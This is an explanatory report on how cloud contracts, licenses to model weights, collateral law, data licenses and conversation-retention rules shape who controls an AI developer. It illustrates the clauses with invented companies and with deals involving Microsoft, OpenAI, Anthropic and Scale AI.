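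### Clauses about money and supply

The invented contract between Alder and Birch, at $350 million a year for five years, shows what to look for.

A *minimum spending* clause may apply to each year or to the whole term. Suppose Alder needs only $250 million of computing in the first year. If the minimum is annual, Alder pays Birch another $100 million for computing it doesn't use. If the minimum covers the whole term, Alder can catch up by using more later. The contract should also make clear whether the minimum falls when Birch delivers late, and whether Alder may let others use spare capacity.

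*Priority of supply* determines who gets chips when there are not enough. Shortages were a problem in 2023, when one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. A promise of "reasonable efforts" would give Alder little protection if Birch preferred its own AI team. A fixed delivery date with a right to leave, as in Anthropic's contracts with Nscale and Lambda, gives much stronger protection, although the right to leave helps little if no other supplier has chips.

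An exclusivity clause may cover training, running models for customers, or sales, so a developer that can train anywhere may still have to sell through one cloud. The clause should specify when the restriction ends, and whether it ends early if the supplier cannot provide enough capacity. The main question about a parity clause is whether the developer may release a model elsewhere before its partner is ready.

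### Clauses about stopping and leaving

*Suspension* is a temporary loss of service, and it is often the fastest power a supplier has. The biggest contracts are mostly secret, but cloud companies publish their standard terms. Amazon's have long allowed it to suspend a customer immediately on notice if it decides that the customer's use poses a security risk, could harm other customers or could expose Amazon to liability. Amazon can also suspend a customer for late payment or another breach, and the customer still owes charges during the suspension. Google's standard terms have usually given customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its usage rules, but have allowed immediate suspension in more urgent cases.

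Developers that spend billions can negotiate better terms, so Anthropic's contracts may differ from these clauses, but the clauses suggest what to ask. Alder should find out whether Birch may act on its own judgment or needs reasonable grounds, how much warning it must give, and whether it can suspend everything because of a problem with one program.

*Termination* ends the contract for good. Amazon's standard agreement has let it do this for any reason on 30 days' notice. Large contracts can have very different terms. Anthropic's leases with Broadcom bind both sides unless one defaults, while either side can end the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice. A contract may let the supplier leave even if the developer can't, so a reader has to check each side's rights separately. Alder also needs time to copy its weights and data before Birch deletes them. Amazon's standard terms have allowed 30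 days for this if the customer has paid its bills.

*Acceptable use* rules list what a customer may not do with the service, such as breaking the law or attacking other computers. No other part of a cloud contract comes as close to covering what a model does. Amazon's standard terms also apply to its customers' users, so a developer could in principle lose service because of what people do with its model. Holyoak's concern about speech would apply if a cloud company used these rules to limit what a model may discuss.

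An *audit* clause may let the developer check the cloud company's security, or let the cloud company check how the developer uses its machines. Standard terms at Amazon have limited Amazon's access to customers' content mainly to what it needs to provide the service or obey the law. Partnership agreements can go much further. At least one in the FTC study required the developer to share financial and performance information. Alder would want to know which of Birch's employees receive such information, and whether any of them work on a competing model.

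*Change of ownership* matters if someone buys the developer or its business. Amazon's standard agreement has required a customer to get Amazon's consent before transferring the contract, while Amazon could transfer it to an affiliate or to a buyer of its own business without the customer's consent. A sale of the developer's shares may not count as a transfer, because the same company remains the customer, so the cloud company may want a separate right to end the contract if the developer comes under new control. Birch could use that right to discourage a rival from buying Alder, even if Birch owned no shares in Alder.

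### Rights on paper and rights in use

The strongest evidence of actual influence concerns access to information. FTC staff saw documents in which a cloud company tracked its partner's revenue, and respondents described employee exchanges as a working practice. There is also public evidence of preferential treatment. In November 2024, Amazon announced that only its cloud customers would at first be able to adapt new Claude models with their own data.

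Evidence that cloud companies direct their partners' decisions is much weaker. The FTC staff noted that consultation rights varied in how much companies had used them and how much they could affect daily operations. The public findings include no case in which a cloud company cut off its partner's computing or blocked a model. The redacted passages might describe one, but OpenAI and Anthropic later signed contracts with competing suppliers, which suggests that their early investors did not tightly control them.

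A complete cutoff would also be very expensive for the supplier. Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the price of its share offering, according to The Tech Portal. Each also expects Anthropic to pay it at least that much for computing. Google might gain customers for its own models by cutting Anthropic off, but probably not enough to make up for the loss.

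Slower delivery is a more realistic danger. A cloud company that is short of chips could serve its own researchers first and blame the shortage, perhaps truthfully. Anthropic would find it hard to prove a breach unless its contract specified delivery dates. Meanwhile, it would have to buy capacity elsewhere at short notice. In 2026, when demand exceeded its supply, it bought $5 billion of such capacity at a considerably higher price than under its long-term contracts.

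## Establishing who can run, copy or seize model weights

A developer that rents a cloud company's chips usually has to keep its model weights on that company's machines too. The cloud company then has the file, but it may lack the key to decrypt it or the legal right to use it. Three questions show who can do what:

1. Who has the file? This includes backups, versions saved during training, and copies at any company that sells or adapts the model.
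2. Who has the key to decrypt it? If nobody has encrypted the file, everyone who has it can read it.
3. Who has the legal right to use it? The right may come from ownership, a license or a lender's remedies after a default. It may cover running the model but not copying or retraining it.

Anyone with the weights file, the decryption key and enough chips can run the model, lawfully or not. Someone with only the legal right has to get the file and the key from whoever holds them, if necessary through a court.

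Suppose Alder, the invented developer, encrypts its weights and stores them with Birch, its cloud company. Alder has also given a decrypted copy to Hazel, a software company with a license to run and adapt the model. Cedar, the credit fund, has lent Alder money with the weights as collateral.

| Party | File | Key | Legal right | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Yes | Yes | Owner, as far as the law recognizes ownership | Run, copy and change the model if it has chips |
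| Birch | Yes, encrypted | No | Only to store and run the model for Alder | Delete its copy or stop the service, but not easily run the model for itself |
| Hazel | Yes | Needs none | Until its license ends | Run the model even if Alder has stopped |
| Cedar | No | No | Only after a default | Demand the file and sell Alder's rights in it |

### Where the copies are

At two bytes per parameter, a one-trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

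During training, the developer regularly saves snapshots called *checkpoints* so that it can resume after a breakdown. Checkpoints can be much larger than the finished model. With one common training method, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters, because it also contains a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages for each weight. Anyone who obtains a checkpoint can extract a working model from it, so a list of the model's copies has to include checkpoints.

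To answer users' requests, a server loads the weights from storage into the chips' own memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the two-terabyte model needs at least 25 chips. Servers usually contain eight chips, so the model would take up four servers. Their 32 chips have 2,560 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 560 for the users' conversations and other working data. If the developer rounds each parameter to one byte, the file shrinks to one terabyte and two servers are enough.

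One such group of servers can handle only a limited number of users, so a large service runs many copies at once. If Alder used all its 20,000 chips in groups of 32, Birch's building would contain 625 working copies of the model.

Ordinary customers never receive the file. They send text to the servers and get text back. But when a cloud company sells the model through its own service, its staff may operate the servers. Alder therefore needs to know whose employees can log in to each group of machines, as well as where the machines are.

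### What encryption hides from the host

Encryption can protect the weights when they are stored or sent across a network, but the chips need the decrypted weights to run the model. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are far too slow for a large model.

Control over encrypted weights therefore depends largely on who keeps the key. Cloud companies commonly create and manage keys for their customers, which protects the weights from someone who steals a disk but not necessarily from the cloud company. A developer can instead keep the key on its own systems and release it only when a server needs it. The developer can later refuse to release the key again, but servers that are already running will still have the decrypted weights.

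*Confidential computing* uses features of the hardware to protect data while a machine is working on it. A typical system works as follows:

1. The server's main processor encrypts its memory, and the AI chips block outside access to theirs. Data travels between them in encrypted form.
2. The hardware produces a signed report of which software it has loaded. This step is called *attestation*, and it relies on secret keys that the chipmakers built into the hardware.
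3. The developer's key server checks the report. If the software is the approved version, it sends the key.
4. The server decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and runs the model.

Birch's administrators then cannot simply read the weights, the users' questions or the model's answers. Birch still knows how many chips Alder is using and when, how much power they draw, and how much network traffic they generate. It can also delete the encrypted file or switch off the servers.

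Alder also has to trust the chipmakers, whose signatures certify the hardware, and its own software, which might leak the weights through a bug. Researchers have extracted secret keys from protected processors by attaching equipment to the memory, and Birch could try the same because the machines are in its building. So confidential computing protects Alder better against a curious employee than against a host determined to steal the model. It also cannot stop customers from training an imitation on the model's answers.

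The same protection makes it harder for the host to oversee how the model is used. If someone used Alder's model to attack a hospital's computers, Birch could not read the conversations. Attestation can help a little, because it can prove to an outsider which version of the model is running, but not how people are using it.

### Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models

The best-documented license to another company's model weights is the one Microsoft holds from OpenAI. In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or *artificial general intelligence*, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft (2019) announced that it would be OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercializing new AI technologies. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could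 choose whether to license any given technology, and would refuse if licensing it went against its mission.

The contract was secret for years. It became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and its definition of AGI closely follows the charter's, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

The definition of AGI mattered because Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to it. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that the companies added a financial test in 2023, under which OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could earn the maximum profits promised to its earliest investors, about $100 billion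 in total.

The companies then changed the terms twice, and Microsoft announced the changes in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). In February 2026, the companies confirmed in a joint statement on Microsoft's blog that the license was still exclusive and that the definition of AGI had not changed.

| Announced terms | July 2019 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
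| Models and products | Some technologies short of AGI, with no end date announced | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive? | Microsoft is the "preferred partner" | Yes, until AGI | No |
| Research methods | Not mentioned | Through 2030, or until AGI if that comes first | Not mentioned |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | Not mentioned | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
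| Effect of AGI on the license to models | The license does not extend to AGI | Microsoft loses exclusivity but keeps the license | None announced |

Even in 2020, Microsoft's license was reportedly broader than "preferred partner" suggests. GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, mentions reports from September 2020 that Microsoft had an exclusive license to GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model.

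The October 2025 terms give Microsoft separate rights to research and to weights. The research rights cover confidential methods for developing models, and models meant only for internal use or research. Apart from those models, they exclude weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models, all of which Microsoft may keep using. Microsoft's rights to an unreleased research model could therefore end in 2030 or earlier, while its rights to a released model's weights last through 2032.

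Both Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* concluded in April 2026 that the AGI clause was gone. This seems right for the weights of released models. Microsoft had already secured its license beyond AGI the previous October, and the exclusivity that AGI would have ended no longer exists. But the companies applied "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" only to OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments. They did not mention research methods, so a declaration of AGI might still end Microsoft's rights to those. The April agreement was still the latest one reported in Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (29 October 2026).

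Microsoft and OpenAI have not announced several terms that matter for safety. In October 2025 they agreed that Microsoft's rights to models made after AGI would come with "appropriate safety guardrails", but they did not explain what these were or who would judge them. They also have not announced whether Microsoft must stop using a model that OpenAI withdraws, or delete its copies when the license ends.

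A licensee can also influence who owns the original model. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, OpenAI needed its investors' approval to merge, dissolve or change its structure. According to GeekWire, Microsoft had provided 85 percent of the capital that counted toward this approval, which gave it an effective veto even though it had no board seat. A Microsoft executive later testified that these rights covered OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

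### Weights as collateral under US law

Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted in some form, governs most loans secured by property other than land. It has no category for model weights, but they would probably count as *general intangibles*, the category that includes software. Alston & Bird's *Structured Finance Spectrum* (2025) defines a general intangible as personal property that Article 9 does not classify elsewhere.

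A lender obtains a claim on the weights in two steps. First, the developer signs a security agreement that describes the collateral, and the lender provides the money. The claim covers only the rights the developer has. Second, the lender files a *financing statement*, a short public notice, normally in the state where the developer is incorporated. Filing protects the lender against most other creditors, and if several lenders file, the first to do so usually has priority.

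Copyright could complicate the second step, because courts have required lenders to record a claim on a registered copyright at the US Copyright Office. But copyright probably does not cover the weights themselves, so the state filing should be the effective one for them. A cautious lender would make both filings if the developer had registered copyrights in related software.

A newer part of the code, Article 12, lets a lender protect a claim on certain digital assets by taking control of them. Alston & Bird counted 32 jurisdictions that had adopted the changes by August 2025. Article 12 suits assets such as cryptocurrency, which one party can have the exclusive power to transfer. An ordinary file of weights is a poor fit, because a lender that holds one copy cannot be sure there are no others.

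No public loan agreement appears to name a developer's model weights as collateral. xAI raised $5 billion in 2025 through secured notes and loans, but the agreements are private, so outsiders cannot check whether they cover its weights.

A lender may still have a claim on a developer's model weights. A security agreement can cover "all general intangibles", which would include the weights without mentioning them, and the public notice, called a financing statement, may read only "all assets". Someone checking a developer should therefore search for financing statements under its exact legal name, then ask for the security agreement and its list of excluded property. The developer may also have promised one lender that it would not pledge the weights to another.

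Lenders to CoreWeave, a cloud company, have a claim on its subsidiary's property, which would not normally include a customer's model. But if they seized servers with disks inside, they could end up holding a customer's weights without any right to use them. Encryption and a duty to wipe the disks would protect the customer.

### What a foreclosing lender obtains

After a default, the lender may sell or license the developer's rights in the weights. But it cannot physically take a file as it could a vehicle, so it will probably need a court order if the developer refuses to hand over the weights and the key. The lender also has to keep the file secret while it looks for a buyer, because trade secret law is probably the weights' main legal protection, and publication would end it.

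The buyer gets no more than the developer had. Chafetz and colleagues describe how a company that fine-tunes another developer's model may possess the adapted weights but need the original developer's consent to transfer them. A company that only uses a model over the internet has a contract for access but no weights to seize, and the provider may be able to prevent the contract's transfer too.

Under Article 9, a customer that obtained a non-exclusive license in the ordinary course of the developer's business keeps it despite the lender's claim. A licensee whose rights predate the lender's claim usually keeps them too. So if Cedar sold Alder's weights, the buyer might have to compete with Hazel, which would still be running the same model.

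Delaying a sale also reduces what the weights are worth to a buyer. Suppose Alder's model could earn a buyer $20 million a month, after computing costs, for the first six months, and that these earnings then halve every six months as better models appear. The weights would bring in $240 million over their remaining life. A dispute that delayed the sale by six months would cut that to $120 million, and a one-year delay would cut it to $60 million. These figures assume that nobody improves the model. Improving it would require researchers, training data and much more compute.

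At $2 per chip per hour, running one copy on 32 chips costs about $560,000 a year, while running the 625 copies in Birch's building would cost $350 million. A buyer could therefore use the weights for its own research on a modest budget, but would need a large supply of chips to take over Alder's customers.

Microsoft's reaction to a crisis at OpenAI suggests how much the staff can be worth. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and many employees threatened to leave. Microsoft already had a commercial license and ran OpenAI's models on its cloud, but it still prepared to hire Altman and the team. It estimated that this would cost about $25 billion, according to GeekWire, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI. The figure doesn't measure only the value of the staff's knowledge, because much of the money would have replaced shares that employees stood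 to lose, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he also wanted to keep them away from competitors.

Old weights without staff may still be valuable to a thief or a hostile government, because a model that can no longer attract paying customers could still help someone write malicious software. A low resale price is therefore no reason to guard the weights less carefully.

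### Published weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can take the model away from everyone who has it. A lender could seize the developer's own copy and remaining legal rights, but thousands of others might already have the file. The developer can release a safer version but cannot make people install it. If its license forbids certain uses, the developer can try to sue people who break the terms, but it has to find them, and the courts have to accept that it has rights in the weights.

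Publishing a model's weights makes users less dependent on the developer, but they still need chips to run it. A cloud company can refuse to run a published model on its machines, though the user can take the same weights to another host.

Publishing the weights would also destroy most of their value as collateral, so a lender with a claim on them will want to prevent it. Licensees may object too. Microsoft did not announce that OpenAI could release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria until the October 2025 agreement. Anyone who expects a developer to publish a model should therefore check whether the developer's lenders and licensees have to agree.

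### Correcting every copy

Suppose Alder discovers that its model gives useful help to people attacking hospitals, and withdraws the model from its own service within an hour. Hazel's copy keeps working because Alder's decision does not change Hazel's file. If Hazel's license has no withdrawal clause, Hazel may also be entitled to keep using the model. It might want to because it has built products on the model or believes that Alder has overreacted.

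Many safeguards are separate from the model weights. Alder may use other programs to block dangerous requests, staff to investigate suspicious customers, and a list of banned accounts. Hazel gets none of these with the weights file, so it needs its own filters and monitoring, and someone with the authority to shut the model down at night. If Hazel retrains the model, it also has to repeat the safety tests, because retraining can weaken the model's refusals.

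A second lawful copy can also help, since Hazel may find a fault that Alder missed or stop using a version that Alder continues to sell. But if each company can run the model independently, both must act to stop it everywhere.

### Clauses for updates, withdrawals and buyers

A license can require Hazel to keep a register of every copy, with its version, its location and the people who can decrypt it. Without a register, Alder would not know whom to warn. The same duties should apply to any company Hazel passes the model to.

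The license should set a deadline for updates, such as seven days for an urgent safety fix, and a date after which Hazel may no longer run the old version. Hazel will want time to test the new version, since an update can break its products. The license could let Hazel keep the old version in encrypted storage for research but not use it to serve customers.

A withdrawal clause has to settle who may order a stop, on what grounds and how quickly. If Alder, the licensor, can order one for any reason, it could use the clause to cripple a competitor, but a dangerous model might run for months if Hazel can contest the order first. A reasonable compromise is for Hazel to stop running the model within 24 hours and for an independent expert to review the order afterward. Alder would refund license fees for the period of the stop, and pay damages if it had no good grounds.

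Alder could enforce such a clause technically by giving Hazel only an encrypted copy, which runs in protected hardware and needs a new key from Alder every day. If Alder stopped sending keys, approved software would shut the model down. But Hazel would then depend on Alder's key server, and might lose service if Alder went bankrupt or its server failed. Hazel could ask for a third party to hold a spare key, but that party would also need to be told about withdrawals. These controls would not work if Hazel already had a decrypted copy.

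Cedar's loan agreement needs similar terms, because the highest bidder for Alder's weights might have poor security or no staff to monitor the model. The agreement could limit a sale to buyers that can store the weights securely, operate the safeguards and accept the same duties on updates and withdrawals. US law lets Cedar and Alder agree in advance on what counts as a reasonable sale, as long as their standards are not manifestly unreasonable. Writing the conditions into the loan would therefore help protect Cedar from later complaints that it turned away a better offer.

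Under such conditions, Cedar will probably lend Alder less if the best offer would be $120 million from any buyer but only $90 million from a suitable one. The agreement should also say what happens if no suitable buyer appears, for example by requiring Cedar to keep the file encrypted or delete it.

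## Establishing who controls training and user data

A buyer of Alder's weights could run the model without its training data, but would need data to train a better one. Data suppliers therefore have most of their power before a training run starts. Records of users' conversations also matter because they may contain the only evidence that someone is misusing a model.

### Five kinds of data

A developer normally combines data from several sources:

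- **Scraped text** is material that automated programs copy from public websites.
- **Licensed archives** are collections, such as a newspaper's back issues, that a developer pays to use.
- **Human ratings and expert tasks** come from people who compare a model's answers or write problems for it to solve. One expert's contribution can cost up to $100, according to Verdict's *Google to terminate Scale AI partnership*.
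- **Training environments** are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of an online shop, where a model practices tasks and a program scores the results.
- **Conversation records** are users' prompts and the model's answers.

Contracts vary, but the usual position is this:

| Data | Owner | Who holds it | What a supplier can withdraw | What remains after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped text | Authors and websites | The developer has a copy | Access to new pages | What the model learned, including passages it can recite |
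| Licensed archive | The publisher or its authors | Both | Updates and the right to use the archive again | The same |
| Ratings and expert tasks | Often the developer, once it has paid | The developer, and perhaps the supplier | Future work | The model's habits, and the supplier's knowledge of what the developer wanted |
| Training environment | The supplier or the developer | Whoever runs it | Access, even during training, if the supplier runs it | The skills the model practiced |
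| Conversation records | Usually the customer | The developer, a cloud company or the customer | Permission to keep or train on them | Anything private that the model memorized, if the developer trained on them |

Of these, a training environment on the supplier's own servers is most like compute, because the supplier can switch it off partway through a run. AI companies often do not train on business customers' conversations. Since March 2023, for example, OpenAI has trained on data sent through its API only if the customer agrees.

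### What data licenses allow

Under its *Data License Agreement* (2024), the US health-data company Tempus AI licenses patient records to Pegasos, its joint venture with SoftBank, after removing identifying details. Pegasos may use the records only for healthcare business in Japan, which can include building AI models, and may pass some of them on to its own customers. If Pegasos does not pay the upfront fee on time, Tempus may cut off access until it does. Tempus redacted the length of the license from the public version.

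Pegasos can exchange some records for others, which immediately ends its license to the old ones. If it has already given a customer access to a record, it can exchange that record only if it can revoke the access. Nobody can revoke a model's training in the same way. The agreement's definition of "results" includes information that Pegasos creates from the data during the license, as long as it does not reproduce the data without permission. This might cover a trained model, but the definition does not mention one.

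Recursion, a drug-discovery company, licenses its public datasets with restrictions on work in neuroscience that explicitly extend to any AI model trained on the data. The license is free, non-exclusive and, with some exceptions, irrevocable. Recursion also buys data, and in 2023 it agreed to pay up to $160 million over several years for access to Tempus's data library (Tempus, 2023).

Reddit's license to Google is closer to what a chatbot developer needs. Since 2024, Google has reportedly paid about $60 million a year for a constantly updated supply of users' posts. Reddit also licenses its posts to OpenAI. In July 2026, while negotiating a renewal with Google, Reddit discussed blocking the company from using its posts for AI, according to TechSpot's *Reddit and major publishers consider blocking Google*. Google's AI answers had reduced clicks through to websites.

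Reddit's shares fell about 9 percent after the news, so investors apparently thought Reddit also had much to lose (IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping*). At the end of 2025, Reddit had $143.7 million of revenue still to come from long-term contracts, mostly content licenses, and expected all but $24.8 million of it in 2026 (Reddit 2026). Reddit also plans to test requiring people to log in to see its pages, which would make unlicensed scraping harder (finanzen.at's *Reddit* (2026)).

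### When a license expires

When the contract expires, the developer normally loses the right to use the archive again. Whether the developer may keep running a model already trained on it depends on the contract. If the contract doesn't cover this, the two sides may argue about whether the model's weights contain a copy of the archive, a question on which lawyers disagree.

Suppose Alder pays Dogwood $5 million a year for its news archive. If Alder only has to delete the archive when the license expires, it keeps its current model but can't use Dogwood's articles to train the next one. If it also has to delete every model trained on the articles, it must train a replacement. Doing so on all 20,000 of its chips for 90 days, at $2 per chip per hour, would cost $86 million. Dogwood could therefore demand far more than $5 million for a renewal, even if its articles were only 1 percent of the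 training text and hardly improved the model.

The cost would be lower if Alder used the articles only near the end of training and saved a checkpoint just before, because it could restart from that checkpoint. Researchers have also developed *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove the effect of particular data without retraining the whole model, but it is hard to prove that none of the effect remains.

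### When Meta bought into Scale AI

Scale AI supplies human ratings and expert tasks to developers. On 12 June 2025 Meta, which trains its own models, announced that it would invest $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the company. The deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta (Fortune, 2025). Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) put the price at around $15 billion and reported that the shares had no voting rights. Wang kept a seat on Scale's board, according to Nguyen's *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* (2025).

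Google, Scale's largest customer, had spent $150 million there in 2024, about 17 percent of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. Within days of the announcement, Reuters reported that Google planned to leave and was talking to Scale's competitors, and that Microsoft and xAI were considering leaving too. Developers feared that Meta would learn their research plans from the work they ordered. The head of Handshake, a Scale competitor, said demand had "tripled overnight", according to Greenbot's *Google ditches Scale AI over Meta ‘espionage’ fears*, which retells the Reuters report.

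Accounts of OpenAI's response conflict. *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported on 16 June that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said the company would keep working with Scale. Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing Scale out and quoted a spokesperson who said this had begun before Meta's investment. Both statements could be true if OpenAI was reducing its orders gradually, but in that case its departure is weak evidence of the effect of Meta's deal. Google's decision is better evidence, although Google had also been spreading its orders among more suppliers for over a year.

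Scale survived without some of its best-known customers. It laid off 14 percent of its staff about a month after the deal, and in 2026 it cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves major AI developers. But it has found more work with large businesses and government agencies, and Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* cites a forecast that its 2026 revenue will exceed $1 billion. Scale AI's *Reliable AI Systems for Critical Decisions* claims that 90 percent of leading generative AI developers are "powered by Scale", but that figure could include developers with small or past contracts.

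Meta's access to Scale's people and information worried customers enough to drive them away, even without voting rights. They could leave quickly because other companies offered similar work, but Scale's staff still knew about their earlier projects. Anthropic would find it harder to leave Amazon and Google, which both invest in it and compete with it, because few other companies could replace the compute they provide.

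### Who keeps users' conversations

Some misuse can't be detected from a single conversation. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work, or split a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks across several accounts. To detect this, a monitoring system has to compare conversations over time, which requires someone to store them.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days when customers use its most capable models, including on other companies' clouds, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Many business customers previously had *zero data retention*, meaning nobody kept their prompts or the model's answers after processing. The current list of models subject to the requirement, in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, includes every version of Claude Fable.

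The table gives the standard terms of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and of Google Cloud, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. Some customers have exemptions. The AWS terms come from *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Bedrock is the service through which AWS sells other companies' models. Microsoft last listed a change to its terms in October 2025.

| Model and where the customer buys it | What the company keeps | Who may review it | Does the developer receive it? |
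|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable, from Anthropic | Everything, for at least 30 days | A few approved Anthropic staff, for example after an automated warning | Yes |
| Claude Fable, on Bedrock | Everything, for up to 30 days | Automated systems and AWS staff | No |
| OpenAI's closed models, on Bedrock | Suspicious traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated systems | No |
| Claude Fable, on Google Cloud | Everything, for up to 30 days | Automated systems and Google staff | Unclear |
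| OpenAI models, on Microsoft's cloud | Samples of suspicious traffic | Automated systems and Microsoft staff | No |
| OpenAI models, from OpenAI | Monitoring logs, normally for up to 30 days | OpenAI | Yes |

These terms can change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Bedrock's customers had to let AWS send their conversations to Anthropic. AWS no longer shares them, so Amazon, which competes with Anthropic, can review conversations with Claude that Anthropic cannot see.

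Google and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of what happens to Fable 5 conversations on Google Cloud. Google tells customers they must allow it to share the conversations with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the stored data stays in Google's cloud. A hospital or bank should settle this in its contract. On Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic runs Claude and processes the prompts itself, according to an answer on the Microsoft Learn forum that cites Microsoft's documentation.

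Many companies objected to the storage rule. Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule (TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026)). Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed systems that look for patterns across conversations without letting their staff read the conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storage in the customer's own cloud account, with warnings that go directly to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the customer gets the full warning and OpenAI learns only the activity's type and severity.

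This difference matters when the customer itself misuses the model. A bank will want to act on a warning that someone has stolen an employee's password, but a company whose managers have ordered a cyberattack will ignore it. OpenAI could still suspend that company based on the limited signal. Anthropic would have to rely more on its filters, which still check every request as it arrives. Some customers are also temporarily exempt from storage while Anthropic introduces its system. On Bedrock, the exemption lasts until the end of 2026, and until then nobody can compare those customers' past conversations.

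### Orders to delete data and models

A regulator can make a company delete models as well as data, which most data suppliers cannot do. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo-app company that it accused of using customers' photos for facial recognition without proper consent. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but it had to delete the photos, the *face embeddings* (lists of numbers that describe each face) and the models it had developed with them. World Privacy Forum argues that without such deletion, a company would keep the gains from its violation. Earlier settlements, including one with Google and YouTube, had not required companies to give up such technology, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*.

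Deletion can come too late to matter much. The dating site OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai about 3 million users' photos in 2014. Clarifai had 12 years to use them before it certified, in April 2026, that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them. The certification followed the FTC's settlement with OkCupid (Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026)). The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing and that OkCupid paid no fine.

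A similar order against the developer of a large general-purpose model would be much more expensive. If the unlawful data were a tiny part of the training set, a regulator might hesitate to make the developer destroy a model that millions of people relied on. The order also would not automatically bind every company that had a copy of the model.

### What an audit would need

An outside examiner who wanted to check a training set, or confirm a deletion, would need:

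1. An inventory of every dataset, with its source, date and license. It should include a *hash* of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. Training logs that show which files each run used, and when.
3. Permission to search the data itself, probably on the developer's premises, since licenses and privacy law may forbid sending out copies.
4. Checkpoints and enough chips to repeat parts of the training. If the listed data does not produce approximately the next checkpoint, the inventory may be incomplete.
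5. A list of everything the developer made from the data, including embeddings, later models and copies that licensees hold.

Repeating 1 percent of Alder's 90-day run would cost about $860,000. The examiner should choose the repeated parts at random after receiving the inventory, but could still miss a small hidden dataset that Alder used elsewhere in the run.

Questioning the finished model is easier but proves less. If Alder's model recites a long passage from Dogwood's archive, the passage was probably in the training data, though it may have come from another website. The archive may also have been in the training data even if the model doesn't recite the passage.

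### Data compared with compute

Data usually gives a supplier less control than compute does. Birch can stop Alder's model within minutes by cutting the power, but the model will keep running if Dogwood refuses to deliver new articles. Once Dogwood has handed over a copy of its articles, it must rely on the contract and the courts.

Replacing a data supplier also tends to be cheaper. Google planned to spend $200 million a year with Scale, while Anthropic's minimum payments to Google for compute average nearly $17 billion. Price is an imperfect measure of dependence, since a cheap dataset may have no substitute, but Google quickly sought other suppliers, which suggests that Scale's work had substitutes.

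A data supplier can have as much control over a developer as a cloud company does if the data license requires the developer to delete trained models, or if the product needs fresh data every day. A chatbot that answers questions about today's news would get worse soon after its news suppliers left. For most other models, the greater danger is a data supplier that is partly owned by a competitor and knows what the developer plans to build next.

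## Measuring how far a developer is locked in

The total cost of leaving a supplier is a rough measure of lock-in, and it determines how far the supplier could raise its price before the developer would leave. Google started looking for other data suppliers within days of Meta's investment in Scale AI, but a developer that wants to leave its cloud company may have to pay for years of computing it will never use.

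### What leaving would cost

The cost has six parts:

**Cost of leaving = P + S + D + T + R + F**

- **P:** payments the developer still owes for capacity it will no longer use, minus anything it can recover by letting others use it
- **S:** rewriting and testing its software
- **D:** output it loses because of the move
- **T:** transferring its data
- **R:** the extra price of replacement capacity, compared with the current contract
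- **F:** discounts, credits or shares it forfeits

R includes only the difference between the two prices, because the developer would have paid the old price anyway. F should leave out any discount in the current price, since R already covers the cost of losing that discount.

Suppose Alder has grown and now pays Birch $10 billion a year for about 570,000 chips, still at $2 per chip per hour. Their five-year contract has four years left. Alder can't cancel it or let anyone else use the chips.

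| Part | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| P | Four years at $10bn | $40bn |
| S | 600 engineers for a year, at $1m each | $0.6bn |
| D | The next model comes out two months late, which costs $600m a month in profit | $1.2bn |
| T | 200 petabytes of data at 5 cents per gigabyte | $0.01bn |
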